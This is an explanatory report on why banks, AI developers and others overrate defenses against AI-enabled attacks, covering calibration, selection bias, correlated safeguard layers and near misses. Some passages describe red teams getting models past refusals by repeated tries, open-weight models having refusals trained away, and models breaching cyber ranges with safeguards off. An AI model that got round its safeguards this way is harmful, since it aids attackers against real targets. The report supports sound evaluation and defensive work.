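# Why organizations overrate their defenses against AI-enabled threats

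## What it means to overrate a defense

An organization overrates a defense when it believes the defense stops more attacks, or limits more harm, than it actually does. This report covers defenses against attacks that use artificial intelligence (AI). These defenses often perform much worse in outside tests than their owners expected.

Suppose a bank's head of security tells the board that the bank's mail filter will stop 95% of phishing emails written with AI. (Phishing emails trick readers into doing things like giving up a password or paying a false invoice.) The bank then hires outside testers, who use a language model to write 200 such emails and send them to staff addresses. The filter stops 120 of them, or 60%, so 80 get through when the board had reason to expect about ten.

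The filter is a defense, meaning any measure an organization takes to stop an attack or limit its harm. Staff training is also a defense, as is a rule that two people must approve a large payment. The emails are an AI-enabled threat, which is an attack that an AI system carries out, assists or makes easier. When attacks are easier, people who could not have done the work themselves can carry them out. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools, which lower the skill an attacker needs.

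The testers are a red team, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organization. The team aims to improve the organization's security by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. When the target is an AI model, the red team may also be a program that writes the attacks.

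Before the test, the head of security could have asked how well such filters usually do. Suppose outside testers had sent the same kind of email to thirty comparable banks, and the banks' filters had stopped 65% of the emails on average. That 65% would be a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in similar cases. This bank's filter may be better, but anyone who says it will stop 95% should be able to explain what makes it different from the other thirty. For a new kind of attack there may be no such record, and the estimate has to rest on judgment and whatever tests the bank can run.

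### Targets of attacks, and developers of AI

Two groups of organizations have to make estimates like this. The first is the targets, such as banks, hospitals, manufacturers and public bodies. They face AI-written phishing, deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of a real person) and automated hacking, and they often rely on defenses they bought from someone else.

AI developers have to judge how well they can keep their own models from helping an attacker. The defenses they build to prevent misuse of their models are called safeguards. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and adding a filter that checks its answers. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes tools that detect harmful outputs or attempts to get around the safeguards, as well as monitoring after release. Because each technique has limits, developers layer several so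 that one may catch what another misses. Layering makes it harder to judge the defense as a whole, because its strength depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks, and testing each layer alone will not show that.

The groups also differ in how readily they learn of failures. When a phishing email gets past the bank's filter and someone pays a false invoice, the bank loses money and will probably notice. A failed safeguard may harm people who have never dealt with the developer, and the developer may never hear of it.

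### Stated confidence and observed frequency

The bank's 95% is a claim about a rate, but people also state confidence in single events. A security manager might be "90% sure" that next month's red team will not reach the payment system. One such forecast is hard to grade, because an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, but a long run of forecasts is easier. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated manager says 90%, the defense holds about 90% of the time.

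The table shows invented results for a security team that made 50 forecasts at each of four levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence that the defense will hold | Times it held, out of 50 | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 58% |
| 80% | 34 | 68% |
| 90% | 36 | 72% |
| 99% | 40 | 80% |

At 60% the team is close to the mark. At 99% it expects one failure in a hundred and gets one in five. Its confidence still carries some information, since the defenses it trusts most do hold most often, but a board that took the numbers at face value would plan for far too few failures. The pattern is not far-fetched: in an experiment led by Casey Canfield of Missouri University of Science and Technology, participants who were 90 to 99% confident identified phishing emails correctly only 56% of the time, according to HCAMag's *How well can your staff detect phishing attacks?*

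A team can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a strong defense from a weak one. For example, if defenses hold 70% of the time overall, a team that gives every defense a 70% chance of holding is perfectly calibrated. Proper scoring rules, which are formulas for grading probability forecasts, account for both calibration and the ability to tell strong defenses from weak ones.

### Three forms of overconfidence

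Psychologists used the word "overconfident" loosely for decades. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) sorted the research into three meanings. About 64% of the empirical studies they found dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement.

Overestimation is believing that one's performance is better than it is. Moore and Healy's example is a student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three. A bank makes the same mistake if it expects its filter to stop 95% of malicious emails and the filter stops 60%.

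Overplacement is believing that one is better than others by more than the facts support. Some organizations really are better than others, so Moore and Healy measure overplacement by subtracting a person's actual advantage from the advantage the person believes in. Suppose the bank believes that its filter stops 90% of attacks and a rival's stops 70%, while the true figures are 60% and 55%. The bank believes it leads by 20 points but actually leads by 5, so it overplaces itself by 15 points.

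Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow. A security team might say it is 90% sure that between 2% and 4% of staff will click on a test email. If the team gives many such ranges, nine in ten should contain the true figure. Moore and Healy report that when researchers ask people for 90% ranges on questions such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. A team can also be overprecise about a weakness, for example by being far too certain that its filter is bad.

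The three should be treated separately because someone can be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others. A company might likewise rank itself below its competitors at detecting deepfakes and still expect to catch far more than it will, so its low ranking of itself would not be evidence that its estimate was accurate.

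A question about a single email can also blur the distinction between overestimating one's performance and being too sure of one's knowledge. If an employee is 95% sure that a message is genuine, but such judgments are right 70% of the time, the employee has made both errors, and we can't separate them using the answers. Moore and Healy suggest asking people how they did over a whole set of items instead.

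### Error, motivated belief and misstatement

These definitions don't cover why a claim was too high. The bank's head of security may have made an honest error, for instance by taking the 95% from the seller's tests on older phishing emails written by people. It may have been motivated belief, if the head of security had argued for buying the filter and so accepted good results quickly and found reasons to set aside bad ones. Or it may have been a knowing misstatement, if the head of security told the board 95% after a private test had shown 60%.

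The remedy depends on why the defense was overrated. Better data and prompt feedback can correct an honest error. They do less against motivated belief, because a person with a stake in the answer can explain the new data away. It helps more to give the assessment to someone who gains nothing from a high figure. Someone who misstates a result on purpose already knows the right figure, but a duty to keep the evidence and a penalty for making claims without it may change that person's conduct.

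Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened, as the case of Workado shows. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the *Complaint* (2025) of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put it online with their test results. The 98.3% came from tests on academic text, but Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text. The FTC alleged that Workado had run no tests of its own on such text. The students had tested the model on non-academic text, and their best accuracy there was 74.5%.

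Someone at the company may have misread the results, read only the number that would sell, or understood them correctly. The advertisements also said the tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, which is harder to explain as a misreading, though it doesn't prove what anyone knew. The FTC did not need to determine that, because an unsubstantiated claim breaks the rule whatever the person making it believed. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the charge was that the accuracy claim "was false or misleading or was not substantiated" when the company made it. In the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), the company neither admits nor denies the allegations.

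The remedy also applies regardless of motive. The FTC's final order, approved 3–0, bars Workado from claiming that a detection product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. Such an order would make a company that had been honestly mistaken check its data before advertising again, while a dishonest one would risk a fine.

### What counts as evidence of overrating

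To show that an organization overrated a defense, one needs:

- a claim that the organization made before it knew the result;
- an outcome that someone independent of the organization measured;
- the same definition of success in the claim and in the measurement.

The last of these causes the most trouble. In the bank's case, "stop" might mean that the filter kept an email out of the inbox, or that the email did no harm, perhaps because the reader deleted it. If the head of security meant that 95% of the emails did no harm, and the testers found that the filter blocked 60%, both figures could be correct.

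The Workado case passes the test, but the gap is smaller than the headline figures suggest. In its press release the FTC set the advertised 98% against 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 98% is accuracy, the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that the model sorts correctly, while the 53% is the share of AI-written texts that it caught. The advertised accuracy of 98.3% should instead be compared with the 74.5% accuracy the students found, a gap of about 24 points. If half the texts in the students' test were AI-written, and both their figures came from the same run, the model must have sorted about 96% of the human texts correctly, where a coin toss would get 50%. The tool still missed nearly half of the AI-written text, which is a serious failing in a detector.

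Tests of AI safeguards raise the same problem. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they got the model to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 31% of requests and another on 89%. The first method was judged on a single answer per request, and the second on the most promising of 392. Extra tries alone can greatly increase the success rate. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. So a developer who says that a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, and a red team that eventually gets through on 98% of its requests, may both be right.

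The measured success rate of an attack also depends on who judges success. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and an automated judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The judge more often mistakes failures for successes on one system and successes for failures on the other, so it reports success rates of 60% and 46%. The test requests can also be flawed. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about using adult dating apps successfully, and answering that hardly counts as a failure.

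Some prior claims are too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, notes that one policy refers to "a high overall recall rate" for refusing harmful requests but never gives a figure.

Other comparisons put two unrelated numbers side by side. SimSpace, a company that runs simulated security exercises, found that 78% of security leaders had high confidence in their defenses, while teams scored as low as 30% in exercises, according to Halldale's *AI Confidence Outpaces Actual Cybersecurity Readiness Scores* (2026). The 78% is a share of leaders, while the 30% is an exercise score, apparently the lowest or close to it. The summary doesn't report any leader predicting a score that their team then failed to reach. SimSpace also reported that 44% of organizations run simulation tests at most twice a year, if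 at all. Such infrequent testing is a reason to question the basis for leaders' confidence, but it doesn't show that the confidence is wrong.

Spending little on a serious threat is not evidence that a company overrates its defense. A company may call AI-written phishing its gravest danger and spend almost nothing to stop it because its managers have no money to spend, or because they know the defense is poor and have decided to accept the risk. That could be a bad decision, but it is overrating only if the managers expected the defense to work better than it does.

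## Why careful assessments of defenses still come out too high

A manager can expect too much of a defense even after testing it carefully and reporting the results honestly. Some of the reasons are mathematical and apply to any organization that compares products or adds up risks. Others come from experiments and accident records, mostly outside computer security. A few are conjectures about how security teams and their suppliers behave.

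### Choosing the defense with the best score

Suppose the bank tests five mail filters before buying one. Each would stop 70% of AI-written phishing emails in the long run, but the bank doesn't know that. It sends each filter about 84 emails, so chance alone typically moves a score about 5 percentage points away from the true rate (the standard error). The bank buys the filter with the highest score and reports that score to the board.

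On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 5.8 points above the true rate, so the board will hear roughly 76%. The highest of five independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.163 × 5 is 5.8. Each test was unbiased, with a score as likely to be too low as too high, but the bank picked the filter with the luckiest score. That score is too low only if all five are, which happens one time in 32.

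Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It follows mathematically whenever someone chooses by a noisy score and then uses the same score as a forecast, and it grows with the number of options. A developer that tests fifty versions of a safeguard and releases the highest-scoring one should expect its score to be too high by about 2.2 standard errors. The overestimate would be smaller if all fifty faced the same test prompts, because their errors would then be partly correlated.

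The effect shrinks when the options really differ, because the option chosen then tends to be the best one. For three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. It falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard error apart and to 0.07 if they are three apart, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in their simulation.

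The bank can avoid the curse by testing the winning filter again on fresh emails and reporting only the new score. It can also pull the score toward the base rate, which is the kind of Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism". If filters of this type stop 65% of such emails on average, a common form of the adjustment is:

adjusted estimate = 65 + w × (score − 65), where w = (spread of true rates)² ÷ [(spread of true rates)² + (standard error)²]

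If the true rates of such filters have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the test's standard error, then w is one half and a score of 76% gives an estimate of 70.5%. If the test is noisier, with a standard error of 10 points, w falls to 0.2 and the estimate falls to about 67%. For a new kind of attack, the bank may have to guess the base rate.

### Many ways in

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a company has twenty paths an attacker could try, such as email, remote login and a supplier's account, and the defense on each has a 99% chance of holding for a year. If the paths are independent, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If each has a 97% chance, it is 54%. Someone who reads twenty reports that each give 97% could easily miss that the company has nearly an even chance of being breached within the year.

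The 82% chance that all twenty paths hold assumes that they fail independently. When the same staff and software protect every path, failures tend to happen together, and the chance rises toward 99%.

The multiplication is also mathematically valid, but it covers only the paths on the list, so a path that nobody thought of counts as perfectly safe. Testers cannot try every route through a program, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of branches. Thirty yes-or-no branches allow more than a billion routes. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) makes the same argument about language models. A developer sees how a model responds to a limited sample of requests and has to predict its responses to all the others.

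Nuclear power illustrates how much an incomplete list of risks can matter. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, looked back at the Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed modern assessment of reactor risk. It predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation in the United States. The world's commercial reactors had three in about 15,000 years, four times the predicted rate. Of the three, only Fukushima came from a kind of risk that the study had covered. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because of poor control room instruments, which the study had left out, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time considered.

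The study, then, was about right on the risks it listed. Three accidents are a small sample, and one happened at a Soviet reactor that the study was not meant to cover. But the assessors had been careful, and most of their error came from the risks they left out.

### Layers that fail together

Organizations often protect a single path with several layers. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. Now suppose that one attack in twenty defeats all three layers, perhaps because it uses a trick that none of them recognizes, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still stops 90% of attacks overall, about 5% now get past all three.

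| Out of 10,000 attacks | Past the first layer | Past the first two | Past all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| One attack in twenty defeats every layer | 1,000 | 526 | 501 |

Each layer stops 90% of attacks when tested alone, whether the two layers are independent or share a weakness. The company can tell the two cases apart by testing the second layer only on attacks that have already beaten the first. The second layer stops 90% of those attacks if the layers are independent, but 47% if they share a weakness.

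The arithmetic is certain, but someone has to measure how much the layers overlap in any real system. There is reason to suspect some overlap in AI safeguards. Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests using a reward model, which scores its answers. Spelda and Stritecky point out that the reward model is built on a language model and can inherit that model's flaws. A filter built on a similar model might inherit them too. They also cite evidence that adding filters makes a model harder to misuse, so an imperfect second layer can still be worth having.

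Failures can also come from interactions between parts of a system. Benjamin and colleagues give the two Space Shuttle disasters as examples. On Challenger, hot gas leaking from a booster joint damaged the fuel tank. On Columbia, foam from the fuel tank punctured the wing. Engineers who test parts separately tend to miss these interactions, and testing the whole vehicle in flight conditions costs too much to do often.

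### Failures that nobody counts

A security team can count only the attacks it knows about. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 malicious emails. Its filter stops 900, and staff notice 20 of the 100 that get through. The bank will record 920 attacks and calculate that the filter stopped 98% of them, although it actually stopped 90%. If staff had noticed only five, the calculated rate would be more than 99%, so the filter seems better when staff miss more of the emails that get through.

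People may learn little even from a failure they notice if it caused no harm. Suppose an employee types a password into a fake login page, but the attacker never uses it. The bank was lucky, yet the team may conclude that its defenses worked. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped avert a failure. They argue that managers fail to learn from these events because they count them as successes and so feel safer. In a later paper, which Bruce Schneier quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur later make riskier decisions.

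This is an established finding, though much of the evidence comes from asking people what they would do in a written scenario. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite scenario studies about space missions and cyberattacks, as well as older field data on people who let their flood insurance lapse after coming through a flood threat without damage.

The Space Shuttle is the best-documented case. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster joints had eroded on flights before the loss of Challenger in 1986, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. A test had shown that a seal would fail only when cut to a depth of its full radius, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the designers had intended no erosion at all. Any erosion meant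 that the joint was behaving in a way nobody understood, and the erosion might be worse next time.

He found that the definition of failure had also become less strict. US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Some people in the Shuttle program argued for counting only blades that had broken completely, and by that standard no engine had ever failed. A bank does the same if it first counts every stolen password as a failure and later counts only those that led to a loss.

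NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimate and 39% at the engineers'.

Even the engineers may have been too hopeful. Benjamin and colleagues report that a NASA analysis made with 30 years of hindsight put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. They estimate that before the Challenger flight, the 25th, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time. These figures also come from a model. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger would have been only about 12%, so either NASA was fairly lucky or the hindsight figure is somewhat high.

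Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell significantly only after accidents had exposed them. The 24 successful flights also could not support a figure like 1 in 100,000, as a later section explains.

NASA had a base rate for the Shuttle's risk. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. He thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. A Shuttle used two boosters, so even 1 in 100 for each meant about 1 in 50 for the pair. Managers rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. According to collectSPACE, John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle program in its last years, told a reporter that "there was no way to know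 at the time" what the real risk was. That is true of the exact figure, but the comparison managers rejected came far closer to the eventual record than their own figure did.

Security teams are in some ways worse off than NASA was. An intruder may stay hidden for months, while everyone knows when a Shuttle is lost. A human attacker also looks for the weakest point, which an eroding seal doesn't do.

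### The demand for confident answers

Estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail varied by source. Feynman reports that an independent engineer put it at 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, said 1 in 100,000. Feynman left open whether the managers believed their figure or meant it for outsiders.

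One possible explanation is that managers understate failures when they report to their superiors. If each of three levels of management halves the failure rate before passing it on, a rate of 16% reaches the top as 2%, even though each manager's change was much smaller than the total. This is conjecture, because people at different levels also have different information, which could produce the same pattern. Surveys that compare security leaders with their staff, discussed later, have the same ambiguity.

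The evidence that people reward confidence is firmer. In experiments described by Wake Forest University (2001), students read forecasts from fictional financial advisers about 24 fictional stocks. Two thirds said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), participants sold advice to one another. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and competition made them more overconfident.

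In the competitive version, buyers saw each adviser's confidence, but not their answer, before choosing whose advice to buy. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, so advisers claimed more and more precision as the rounds went on, according to *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. This escalation disappeared when each buyer dealt with only one adviser. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence was stronger. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) add that some advisers may knowingly overstate their certainty because they expect to benefit.

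The market for security products plausibly works the same way, though this is conjecture. A seller who says that a filter will stop 60 to 80% of AI-written phishing has to compete with one who says 98%. Buyers could correct for this by checking how earlier claims turned out, but they rarely have such a record and may never learn about the attacks a product missed.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that testing and alignment methods cannot deliver the guarantees that the public and regulators want, and that AI developers instead offer visible safety routines that also support commercial development. They are interpreting public statements and known technical limits, so their argument doesn't show what people inside any company believe about their safeguards.

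An organization's own checks don't always remove overconfidence before it does harm. NASA had a formal review before every Shuttle flight, but Feynman found that its standards often became gradually less strict. Reviewers kept accepting a known risk because earlier flights had survived it. Checks seem more likely to work if the people who carry them out have the power to say no. *Overconfident CEOs are at their best alongside experienced board members* (Anderer, 2024) reports a study in which experienced board members with real power tempered overconfident chief executives.

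### Assessments go out of date

A test measures a defense against the attacks available at the time. If attackers then improve, the result becomes too high even though nobody made a mistake. This follows logically, but how quickly it happens with AI has to be measured.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and that two newer models then exceeded that trend. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks,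 using a 50% success rate.

These differences matter to a company that tests its defenses once a year. Over twelve months, task length increases by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every 8 months, 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months, and about 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Task length is an imperfect measure of attack strength, however. The AI Security Institute warns that models do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly and do well on others that people find hard. Its tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs, and the results don't show how well those skills work against defended systems. A tenfold increase in task length might make a bank's unpatched servers much easier to break into without weakening its rule that two people must approve a large payment.

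Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, come closer to a real attack. After a model completed one of the AI Security Institute's ranges in April 2026, the institute built harder ones in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the company's two newer models succeeded in every completed run. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute specializes in testing AI, yet it had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

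The result has important limits. The models ran with their safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A company whose staff watch for intruders would be a harder target. The size of the jump also depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, used other hacking challenges. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

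The fact that the safeguards were off may matter less over time. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, and can often train away their refusals. These models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on hacking tasks in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The institute cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in capability on the same schedule.

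Developers' assessments of their own models can go out of date even faster. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI said that tests of its upcoming Astra model "over the past few days" had led it to conclude that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. A safeguard that seemed adequate for a weaker model might not be adequate for Astra. It therefore makes sense for an organization to repeat its tests when a much stronger model appears, even if its annual tests are not yet due.

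### Reasons to underrate a defense

Some incentives can lead people to understate defenses. A head of security who wants a larger budget has a reason to describe the bank's defenses as weak. So does a seller, at least until the customer has bought the product. SimSpace, which published the comparison between leaders' confidence and their teams' exercise scores, sells such exercises. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how the company chose them. How much these incentives distort assessments is conjecture. The same head of security might understate the defenses before the budget meeting and overstate them once the money has been spent.

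Another reason is psychological. Moore and Healy found that people tend to underestimate their own performance on easy tasks and overestimate it on hard ones. A team whose filter stops 99% of crude, mass-produced spam might guess that it stops 95%, but could overrate the same filter against well-written AI phishing, which is harder to stop.

Public agencies may also lean toward alarm, since critics are likely to blame them more for a missed threat than for a false warning. In November 2026 the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). The call for investment doesn't show that the warning was exaggerated, and the record so far is mixed. As of September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of software fixes (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).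 On November 3 the agency's head spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had still not seen more exploitation of software flaws (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency thought that established security practices still worked, and that organizations that neglected the basics had less room for error.

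## Experiments on overconfidence, from executives to AI agents

Researchers need questions with checkable answers to measure how often people overrate their own judgment. Attacks on organizations rarely provide such questions, so most of the good evidence comes from fields other than security.

### Quiz questions and weather forecasts

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the early experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976) and updated the review in 1982. The US Defense Department's research agency sponsored the work, which includes "Our alarm system is foolproof" as an example of a claim that might need a probability.

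In a typical experiment, people answer two-choice questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. They also state how likely they think each answer is to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The researchers then check how well calibrated people are by comparing these probabilities with the share of answers that were right. In most of these experiments, people were overconfident.

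People did worse when they had to give ranges for unknown quantities. Researchers asked for ranges wide enough that only 2% of the true values should fall outside them, but 20 to 50% did.

Weather forecasters were the main exception. When they gave a probability of rain, it rained about that often. They had stated probabilities every day for years and soon learned whether it had rained, which may be why they did well. A security team gets much less feedback. Training can supply some feedback and improve calibration, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that the improvement carried over to only some other tasks.

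Knowing a subject well did not make people better judges of their own answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both and were no better calibrated on psychology. An expert on mail filters will probably be right about filters more often than other people, but if this result applies more widely, the expert's "90% sure" is no more reliable than anyone else's when each person answers questions that are equally hard for them.

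Even amateurs were not always overconfident. In one study, 150 Israeli students made 1,921 forecasts about President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as whether he would meet Mao. Their probabilities closely matched the outcomes, and Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain why.

### Finance executives

One might expect senior executives to do better than students answering quiz questions, who have little reason to care about the result. Executives make forecasts for a living and face market penalties for bad ones.

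Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), tested this with 40 quarterly surveys, mostly of chief financial officers at American companies, between 2001 and 2011. Each survey asked for a forecast of the S&P 500 stock index's return over the next year. It also asked for a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so for about 36% of the 13,346 forecasts.

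The executives' ranges were far too narrow. On average they ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points. From 1950 to 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns covered 42.2 points. If returns follow a bell curve with that spread, a 14.5-point range will contain the return only about 34% of the time, even when perfectly centered, so narrowness alone is enough to account for the result.

The return fell below the low figure 30.5% of the time and above the high figure 33.2% of the time, so the errors were not mainly due to optimism. The ranges were too narrow, an error called overprecision. A bank can make this error even when its central estimate is right. If it expects its filter to stop between 68% and 72% of malicious emails, and the true figure varies between 50% and 90% from month to month, it will be unprepared for the bad months.

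These results call for some caution. Only 5 to 8% of the executives who received each survey answered it, though Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply. The 13,346 forecasts also cover only 40 outcomes, and because those one-year periods overlap, they amount to about ten separate years. Those years included the 2008 crash. In a calm stretch from 2003 to 2006, the ranges contained the return 59% of the time, which is higher than the overall figure but still well below 80%. After allowing for the overlap, the researchers put the standard error of the overall figure at 7.8 points, so its gap of about 44 points from 80% is very unlikely to be chance.

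Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause either. In one survey, the researchers asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of the executives came within a year of it. Those who missed by more did not give narrower ranges for the market. Ben-David and colleagues cite a separate study of Japanese chief executives, which found that 36.3% of their forecasts fell within the 80% ranges.

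The executives seemed equally sure about their own companies. According to a summary from CEPR, a network of economists, their ranges for returns on their firms' projects implied a volatility of 5.3%, while returns on capital at public companies had a volatility of 36.5%. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give them for their own projects.

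Experience helped only a little. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed executives who answered the survey repeatedly. After the market landed outside an executive's range, the next range was about 7.5 points wider on average, but it needed to be another 23.1 points wider, the trade publication Benefits Canada reports. Even the executives with the longest records did not become well calibrated, although they received a clear answer every time.

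### How much of the overconfidence is real

Some of the overconfidence in these experiments comes from the way researchers measure it. The dispute is about what psychologists call the hard-easy effect, the pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones that Moore and Healy also found. Across 16 tests that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were less confident on the harder tests, but their confidence fell less than their accuracy did.

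Random error can produce a similar pattern without any bias. Suppose that each of a company's defenses has a 75% chance of holding. The security team's estimates are right on average, but random error makes half of them 90% and the other half 60%. The defenses hold 75% of the time whichever estimate the team gives, so the team looks overconfident when it says 90% and underconfident when it says 60%.

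The limits of the confidence scale add to the problem. In a two-choice experiment, participants can't state a confidence below 50%. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether European or Asian children had drawn certain sketches, 53% of the answers were right. On a task that hard, almost any large error in confidence has to be toward overconfidence, while someone who is right 95% of the time has much more room to be underconfident.

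Researchers can also make people look overconfident by choosing trick questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Many people will confidently and wrongly choose Ireland. The psychologist Peter Juslin argued in 1993 that people are well calibrated when researchers draw the questions at random from a natural set. In 2000 he and two colleagues reported that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared once they corrected for the ends of the scale and a related statistical problem. Measured overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so anything that lowers measured accuracy, including bad luck, raises it.

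The objection about trick questions is weaker in security, because attackers choose what staff have to judge and design phishing emails to deceive them. But testers who use only the most deceptive emails they can find will overestimate how overconfident staff are about their ordinary mail.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argued that a reasonable person who gets no feedback between forecasts should expect to be well calibrated only if the events are independent. Suppose a bank uses the same filter in 50 branches, and its head of security thinks there is a 90% chance that the filter is sound. She is right to say 90% for each branch, but the filter will hold in either 100% or 0% of them, depending on whether it is sound. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought that the earlier findings of overconfidence were probably valid.

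Small samples can also hide poor calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a simulated forecaster who says 80% when the right figure is 70%, and 20% when it is 35%. On a test of 100 questions, the chance that this forecaster looks perfectly calibrated can be as high as one half. A security team that makes a dozen forecasts a year would need many years of records before anyone could judge its calibration with much confidence.

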